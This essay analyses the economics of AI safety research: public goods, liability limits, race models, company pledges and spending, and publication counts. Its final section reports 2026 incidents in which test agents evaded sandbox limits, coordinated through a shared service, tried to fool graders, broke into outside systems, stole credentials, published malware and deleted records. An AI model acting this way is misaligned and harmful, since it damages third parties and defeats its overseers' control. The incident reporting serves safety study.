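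Suppose the study is worth 12 to one of the companies, perhaps because it has the most customers. That company would come out 2 ahead after paying the full 10, so it does the study alone. The others still get 4 each, and the public still gets 30. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies his idea to powerful states, which might pay for AI safety out of self-interest even if no one else contributes.

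Companies don't always neglect public goods, and a market leader is more likely to pay for them than one of many small firms. But if the study costs 10 and is worth 12 to each of two companies, each has a reason to wait, because it gains 12 if its rival pays and only 2 if it pays itself. Both may put the study off for years, which is harmful if safety research needs a long lead time.

### Secret methods and findings that help rivals

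Blomquist and colleagues, of Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and other institutions, argue that AI safety is a global public good. One country can use a safety technique without leaving less for others. AI researchers have usually published their work openly, so even protected techniques tend to spread eventually. A lower risk of catastrophe benefits every country, including those that paid nothing to reduce it.

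The term "public good" describes safety better than it describes the resources and methods used to achieve it. Safety research requires computing power and skilled staff, and a company that hires a researcher leaves one fewer for everyone else. Testing tools are easy to share, but Blomquist and colleagues point out that countries may keep them private to protect a technological lead. Economists call a secret method a club good because its owner can keep others from using it.

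Secrecy can make research profitable while wasting most of its value. Suppose one of the five companies keeps its study secret, and having the only safer model raises the study's value to that company from 4 to 12. The company will now pay the 10 that the study costs. But the other four companies get nothing, and the public is safer only when it uses that company's model. If the public gets a fifth of the original benefit of 30, the total benefit is 12 + 6 = 18 instead of 50.

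The label also fits badly when a safety finding makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this entanglement, and say it creates a conflict between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of dangerous abilities. A company has good reason to fund research that makes its models both safer and more capable, but it also has reason not to share the findings, because rivals will use them to improve their own products. If a finding only makes models safer, a company loses little by publishing it but had little reason to fund the research. Public money would therefore do the most good if spent on research that improves safety without improving the product.

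### Damage that a company cannot pay for

A company has less reason to prevent an accident if the harm falls on strangers. Courts can correct this by making the company pay compensation, but they cannot collect more than it has.

If a company worth 100 faces a 10% chance of an accident that would do 50 worth of damage, a safeguard that halves that chance cuts the expected damage from 5 to 2.5. If the safeguard costs 2, a company that has to pay for its accidents will buy it. If the risk is instead a 1% chance of damage worth 10,000, a safeguard that costs 2 and halves the chance saves society an expected 50. But the company can't lose more than 100, so its own expected loss falls only from 1 to 0.5, and it won't buy the safeguard.

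Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, expected companies to give too little weight to catastrophic failures for this reason. All three listed OpenAI as their affiliation. They added that some harms, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to attribute to one company, and that future generations cannot sue.

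Compulsory insurance helps with accidents that would bankrupt a company but not its insurer. For accidents that would bankrupt the insurer too, somebody has to set limits before the company releases its system, because there will not be enough money to pay for the damage afterwards.

Ordinary incentives may work quite well for smaller accidents. Customers avoid products that fail, and a company with a bad reputation has to charge less. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), an analysis of frontier AI, concludes that fierce competition should lead companies to spend heavily to prevent many kinds of accidents. Much of that spending is hard to distinguish from spending on quality, because a model that ignores instructions is both less safe and less useful.

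The same analysis argues that companies still neglect research into catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and cites reports that leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Those reports are stronger evidence that developers hurry before a release than that they do too little research. But the conclusion is consistent with companies' financial incentives, since the accidents that customers notice are mostly ones a company could afford to pay for.

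Customers can also only reward safety that they can recognise. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which passengers cannot check. Boeing left the MCAS software out of the 737 MAX manual, so even the pilots could not have told their airlines to avoid it. The MAX also shows that a company can neglect a risk that it will have to pay for. If Boeing's managers had understood the danger, the company could presumably have prevented the crashes for far less than it lost because of them. Liability gives managers a reason to look for flaws, but they may still fail to find them.

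### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Liability and public goods would matter even to a company without rivals. Race models add the fear of coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents one of the earliest race models for AI.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so more safety slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as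 bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All of them then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, because with probability *s* the rival's AI would have worked and cost it *e*. Against that, its own AI becomes riskier by *ε*, which matters only if it wins. The gain and the loss balance when

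*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The teams take more risk when there are more of them or when they dislike one another more. They take less when *μ* is large, because differences in capability then decide the race and cutting corners seldom changes the result.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second-place team can overtake it by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would expect about *s* − Δ from winning, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) from losing. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader wins with a system that has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

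There is also a case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. The formulas for all three cases give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, range of capability and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
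| 5 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about where they or their rivals stand. A team without this information can't tell when a little less safety would win the race, but a team that sees a rival just behind it can. Knowing every team's position is usually more dangerous than knowing only one's own, but it can be safer when capability and enmity both matter little.

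In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that ignorance described the real situation fairly well, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now compare their models on public tests within days of a release, which puts them closer to the right-hand column. Armstrong and colleagues warn, however, that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

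The model also gives some support to Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that early research eases competitive pressure by reducing what teams must give up for safety. Suppose research halves the capability a team loses for a given level of safety, so that its score is *c* − *s*/2. Doubling every score leaves the ranking unchanged and gives 2*c* − *s*, which is the original race with twice the range of capability. The first two rows of the table therefore show the race before and after the research. When everyone knows everything, the chance of disaster falls from 67% to 42%. The calculation assumes that all the teams can use the improved method, which is a reason to publish it.

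Making first place less valuable would also help. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to companies that promise to share any enormous profits from AI. If sharing makes losing the race less bad, it should have a similar effect to lowering enmity. Halving *e* in the second row cuts the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%, again with full information.

### Does it matter how many companies compete?

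In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, an extra team usually makes things worse, though it can help if teams know only their own capabilities and those capabilities vary widely. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines the number of competitors more closely. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which makes a firm more likely to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays it. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes.

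The three economists also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, although AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that builds it.

A simple example shows how that can happen. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and a catastrophe means a loss of 100 for every firm, whoever caused it. With few firms, the chance of catastrophe might be 40%, so building AGI first is worth 60 − 40 = 20. With many firms, the chance might be 60%, so building it first is worth 40 − 60 = −20. Every firm would then prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that holds back while a rival builds it can expect −60, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of the gain. Dziuda gives much the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy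 school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. It may explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and why companies might sincerely want rules that bind both them and their rivals.

In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes catastrophe less likely. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few rivals can use the extra resources for safety as well as capability. Impatience is probably part of the reason. When AGI is worth having, one motive for working faster is to enjoy the benefits sooner. A firm with more resources will reach AGI fairly soon anyway, so it can move some of its effort to safety.

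Above the critical number of firms, the reasoning reverses, because firms would like to delay AGI and spending on safety helps to do so. If every firm has more resources, AGI will come soon whatever any one firm does, so spending on safety does less to delay it. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race among many firms safer but a race between two or three more dangerous.

The advice to have fewer firms depends on the model. A year earlier, one of the three economists had found that two competitors were the worst case. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology, and a disaster occurs if anyone passes an unknown threshold. The reward for being slightly more reckless than the others is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This falls from 0.25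 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten, because a small advantage matters less when there are more competitors. If the prize is small compared with the cost of a disaster, adding competitors makes them more careful, though a single developer is still the safest.

Polborn also found that a player who is more careful than the rest achieves nothing, because the most reckless player alone determines the risk. In the 2026 model, by contrast, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too. The two papers share an author but have different implications for whether a regulator should allow a merger or praise one company for its restraint.

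### Separating the race from the externality

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the race and how much from the harm that labs impose on one another. His model covers the period between an AI that can automate programming for machine learning and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The labs choose how much computing power to use for capability research. A lab that slows down reaches the more advanced AI later, but safety researchers have more time to learn.

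Let *V* be the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the total hazard. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, *π* is the share of the industry's final value that the winner receives as a prize, and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning it. The *N* in front of *r* comes from the externality. With three labs, each counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, so the hazard has to be three times as large to affect the lab's decision. The last term comes from the contest for the prize.

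With Gan's figures for three labs, *Nr* is 0.75% a month and the contest adds 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. If the labs chose a single rule, binding on all of them, to maximise their joint value, they would accept a delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, or 0.25%.

| Conditions | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 75% |
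| No reward for arriving early, externality remains | 0.33% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds, contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest eliminates 91% of the difference between racing and a common rule if done before removing the externality, but only 39% if done after. The average is 65%. The contest and the externality make each other worse, because a lab that ignores most of the hazard weighs less harm against the prize.

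Gan offers these numbers as an illustration. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by forecasters at the AI Futures Project. If the chance is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. He also chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, so the strength of the contest is an assumption of the model, not a result. The common rule in the table stretches an 18-month period to 69 months, which companies would be unlikely to accept. The best rule that delays arrival by at most a year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

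In his model, safety research helps less during a race than it does in Armstrong's. If labs learned 25% more from each month of safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% with the labs moving at the same pace. But they respond by speeding up, so it falls only to 66%. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the chance to about 54%, and again the labs speed up. Speeding up cancels only part of the gain in safety, so the research is still worth doing.

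Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability findings at once. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more information meant more danger, but the teams they describe learn only how capable their rivals are. Gan's labs receive the findings themselves, so none can get ahead. He admits that real publication falls well short of this, because labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who can read what they publish.

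The model leaves out losses to anyone other than the companies, so a rule that suited all three could still be too risky for the public. Liability and regulation have to deal with this externality.

### When rivals can cooperate

The race models suggest that companies might want to restrain themselves together. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked what would make this possible. Suppose that a company receives *a* if it and its rival are both careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless, and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it does better to be careful when

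*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

Askell and colleagues say that companies are more likely to cooperate by being careful if they trust each other more (a higher *p*), gain more from shared caution (a higher *a*), lose less by being careful alone (a higher *b*), gain less by cheating (a lower *c*) and suffer more when everyone is careless (a lower *d*).

Let *a* = 3, *b* = 0, *c* = 4 and *d* = 1. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would do better if both were careful. Trusting the rival more doesn't change this, because the left side is 3*p* and the right side is always larger, at 3*p* + 1. Suppose that fines or lost customers cut *c* from 4 to 2. Being careful then becomes the better choice if the company thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. If it also loses less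 by being careful alone, so that *b* rises to 0.5, the threshold drops to 33%.

One objection to the pessimistic view is that an accident at one company would hurt all of them, by frightening customers and prompting stricter laws. The objection is partly right, because this shared harm gives each company a reason to make its rival safer, by sharing findings or insisting on inspections. But it gives a company no more reason to be careful itself, since a rival's accident hurts it even if it was careful. If the harm takes 1 off both *b* and *d* in the version with the 50% threshold, the threshold stays at 50%.

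After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Askell and colleagues say that people generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear programme and impose real penalties. Most nuclear operators were also regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers to better-run neighbours. AI companies compete for the same customers, so they would find it harder to share anything that improves their products.

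Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by reaching the market first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make carelessness too expensive. If so, a race is dangerous mainly where those incentives are weak.

### Does safety slow a company down?

The most serious objection to the race models is that they assume the conflict between safety and speed that they seem to prove. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman subtract safety from a team's score. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues would get very different results if safety made a firm faster, so they assume that it takes time. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND model of two countries, assume that either country can always speed up by taking resources away from reducing risk.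 *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes that safety slows development, and cites AI laboratories that closed their safety teams.

Human-feedback training is a counterexample, because it made models both more helpful and less prone to invent information. No company in a race would give up a method like that. Suppose that in Armstrong's model, safety up to a level of 0.6 put a team at no disadvantage, because customers insisted on that much. Every team would then provide at least 0.6, and the race would affect only the remaining 0.4. That remainder might still include most of the danger if it covers the rare failures that customers have never seen.

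The models also assume that coming first is very valuable. Askell and colleagues admit that this may be false, and they describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. A company that arrives second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think latecomers often do better. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race too. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, invites readers to try their own estimates of the chance of disaster.

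Even where their assumptions hold, the race models are mostly about precautions, such as holding back a finished system for more tests. Research for systems several years away is different because it uses staff and computing power but doesn't delay the next release by much. The public-good problem is probably the larger obstacle to this research, since other companies will have plenty of time to use the results. A race can still discourage it, because a company that expects the race to be over in two years gains little from a method that will be ready in five.

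## What companies and governments have pledged and spent on safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to fund the kind of research that companies are likely to neglect, according to the economic argument. The research concerned systems far more capable than any that existed, would probably do little for the next product, and needed computing power that other teams wanted.

### OpenAI's 20%

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, one of the inventors of human-feedback training. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work.

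OpenAI's 20% pledge covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. If it had secured 100 units by then and used 100, 200, 400 and 800 units in the next four years, the promised 20 units would be 1.3% of the total used.

The team of about 25 people lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and gave its members other jobs. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. All of them said that the team never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the figure, which could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

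There is good evidence that the team was short of chips. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". It is harder to prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because it had announced that it expected many teams to contribute, and three of the four years were still to come. But OpenAI probably would not have disbanded the team in the first year if it had planned to deliver most of the computing power in the fourth.

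Competition may not fully explain the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources thought it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, a job Altman soon regained. Another source thought the team had faced a shortage from the beginning. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's criticism by stressing rigorous tests and close feedback from real models. Such work helps with the next release, but Sutskever and Leike's team had been preparing for systems several years away.

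### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to have stricter safeguards ready if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the company would pause development and release if those safeguards weren't ready.

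The policy set no research budget, but it gave Anthropic a commercial reason to fund safeguards, because the company could not release its next model without them. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. The company began using the stricter safeguards in May 2025, at what it considers a reasonable cost. GovAI counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

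On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with narrower ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July edition, applies them to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic now commits itself to delay in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
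- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

One of Anthropic's reasons was that it could not tell when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. This is also a lead-time problem, because such studies take longer to run than the next model takes to build.

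Anthropic also blamed politics, saying it had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to act, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

The policy describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Polborn reaches a similar conclusion about one company being cautious alone, using a 2025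 model. The policy's new rule about leads resembles the leader's choice in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition affects safety decisions, but it comes from a company explaining why it weakened a promise. Anthropic also admits that it had not yet faced the situation it feared. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the old policy and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. In April 2026 Anthropic added to the new policy that it may pause in other circumstances, and it now says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

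A promise to match careful competitors could encourage cooperation, because a company that takes precautions has less reason to fear that Anthropic will take advantage of its caution. But the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, so one secretive or careless company can cancel it. Neither commitment requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race models.

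Anthropic has added public risk reports every three to six months, outside reviews of some of those reports, and public safety goals on which it grades itself. These should make neglect easier to notice, but the company does not have to hold back a model if it misses a goal.

### What companies publish

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, a working paper for the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured what share of generative AI papers were about safety or reliability. They collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "alignment", then used an OpenAI model to discard papers that were not about safety or reliability. That left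 1,178 papers, or 12.5% of the total.

They also divided the credit for joint papers, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counted as half an OpenAI paper. By this method, about one in six of the companies' papers (255 of 1,527) and one in eight of the universities' (438 of 3,578) were on safety and reliability.

The companies' share was no lower than the universities', which suggests that companies don't simply neglect safety. But the definition favors companies, because its alignment category includes making a model functional and helpful, which any company would do to sell it. Companies mainly studied alignment and testing, while research on bias was much more prominent at universities.

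Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers for words linked to particular risks. The percentages below are their counts as shares of each group's total output.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Medical settings | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Persuasion, addiction, flattery and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |

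Relative to their total output, companies published twice as much as universities on mistakes that their own customers would notice, but about a third as much on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This is roughly as expected if companies neglect externalities. However, the numbers are small, and universities may write more about medicine because many of them have medical schools.

Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps on commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think distracts companies from present harms. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, worried that companies would prepare too little for rare disasters. The paper by Strauss and colleagues can't settle the disagreement, because its alignment category combines research on deceptive models with work on making chatbots useful.

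### Why papers and headcounts mislead

A company can do more research while publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found signs that publications fell generally between 2023 and 2024, and especially steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be keeping findings from competitors. Their data also omit the final version of Ouyang and colleagues' InstructGPT paper. Adding it would barely change a count of more than a thousand papers, even though it had about 13,000 citations. A large number of papers also doesn't guarantee progress, as the nearly 14,000 on adversarial examples show.

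Counting people has similar problems. OpenAI's team had about 25 members, but the headcount doesn't reflect whether they got the chips they asked for. Companies also decide who counts as a safety researcher, and an engineer who trains a chatbot on human feedback could reasonably be counted on either the safety team or the product team.

Spending estimates are also incomplete. The software engineer Stephen McAleese estimated that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in one year, apparently 2024, according to the Indian news site DT Next. He used grant databases, which would miss most of what companies spend on their own staff and computing power, so his figure is a better guide to public and charitable funding than to total spending.

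### Sharing findings and costs

Companies publish some of their safety research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety papers than any of the six universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. This kind of cooperation takes few resources, and each company benefits if its rival is safer.

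Joint funds are a harder test of a company's willingness to pay for safety research, because its competitors can use the results. The largest recent example is the Alignment Project, launched in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and funds research. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and Canadian and Australian public bodies among the other supporters. Charitable funders also contribute.

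OpenAI's reasons for contributing to an independent alignment research fund fit the theory of public goods well. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and that outsiders can pursue ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. It also wanted to support research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. OpenAI is covering about a fifth of the fund and said it would have no influence over which projects are funded.

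The first round funded 60 projects in eight countries, at an average of about £450,000 each. The UK AI Security Institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101. Funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at the same average would have cost about £18 million more. Some of them may have had flaws that only the full application revealed, but a shortage of applicants did not limit the fund. The institute planned a second round for the summer.

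Governments seem more willing to pay for protection against particular threats than for alignment research. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) reports that a British plan of 24 October assigns £415 million to four security programmes, about fifteen times the size of the Alignment Project's fund. The plan includes £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities and £60 million for a national "cyber shield". OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. Better defences can limit the damage from AI misuse, but they don't show developers how to make a model pursue the goals they intend.

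### How much would be enough?

Spending little may still be right if the danger is slight or the research doesn't work. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones tried to calculate what American society should spend. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a 0.3% risk of death. He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

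In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end of it there is a single chance of extinction. If they spend *x* on safety, that chance is

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk without any spending, *φ* is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and *α* measures how well the spending works. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% and spending could remove half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case, and assumes that people will develop advanced AI regardless.

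| Assumptions | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

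Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The best level can drop to zero quite suddenly. In the model, it is 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove a fifth of the risk, but zero if spending can remove only a tenth.

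Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 3,000 times McAleese's estimate of worldwide spending.

However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, a quarter of what it costs. The discrepancy appears to come from a mismatch of units. The formula includes the effect of ten years of spending but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it in effect includes only one year of the cost.

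Counting all ten years of spending has the same effect on the formula as dividing the risk by ten. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP if the risk is 10%, and 8.3% if it is 5%. If the risk is below about 2.4%, people who care only about those now alive should spend nothing. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People who accept those estimates can still justify enormous spending, but the claim that a 1% risk is enough does not hold under his baseline assumptions.

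Jones's curve also makes the first dollar only slightly more effective than the billionth. Early spending is worth far more in Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, which matters when so few people have worked on safety. A rougher calculation doesn't require choosing a curve. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. An extra $100 million, which would roughly double the grants McAleese counted, would therefore pay for itself if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 34 million.

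Nobody can measure an effect this small, and research that also speeds up AI might increase the risk. But anyone who thinks safety research helps at all will probably think another $100 million would have that much effect. This is a good reason to think the world spends too little on grants for safety research, but not to think it should spend hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument is weaker for companies, because outsiders can't add up their internal spending.

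Gilson reports that Jones would consider taxing GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, to pay for safety research. Every developer who bought chips in the country would contribute, so none could gain an advantage by leaving its domestic rivals to fund the research. Developers abroad would still get the published findings for free.

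## The AI agent incidents and training pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both companies investigated the accidents at length and published much of what they found, so the accidents can help show whether a shortage of safety work has done any harm, which spending figures do not.

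### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability, but it intended each agent to work alone and without Internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions by using a shared software service as a message board and as a route to the Internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data.

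Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the attack for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete as set. These agents wanted to fool the program that marked their work, and searched Hugging Face for clues to how it worked. This did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check they were trying to get past. Some agents read the board, described the attack as unethical and left.

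OpenAI had several chances to stop this, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and found that agents had reached the Internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run, but they decided they did not need to stop it. The shared service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the people in charge of the repair did not know how much the messages mattered. The agents had a new message board the next day. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI linked it to its own agents.

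### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents. An outside company had built hacking exercises for Claude models and left an Internet connection open by mistake, though the models were told that they had none. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted some of the company's records. An unreleased model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped when it identified them as real.

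Anthropic first said that the models had mistaken the Internet for part of the simulation. In a later assessment, it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added evidence that the systems were real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do harm, but its behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes this as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. It also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

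### Known precautions and unsolved problems

Earlier work could have removed some of the causes. For others, nobody had a reliable remedy.

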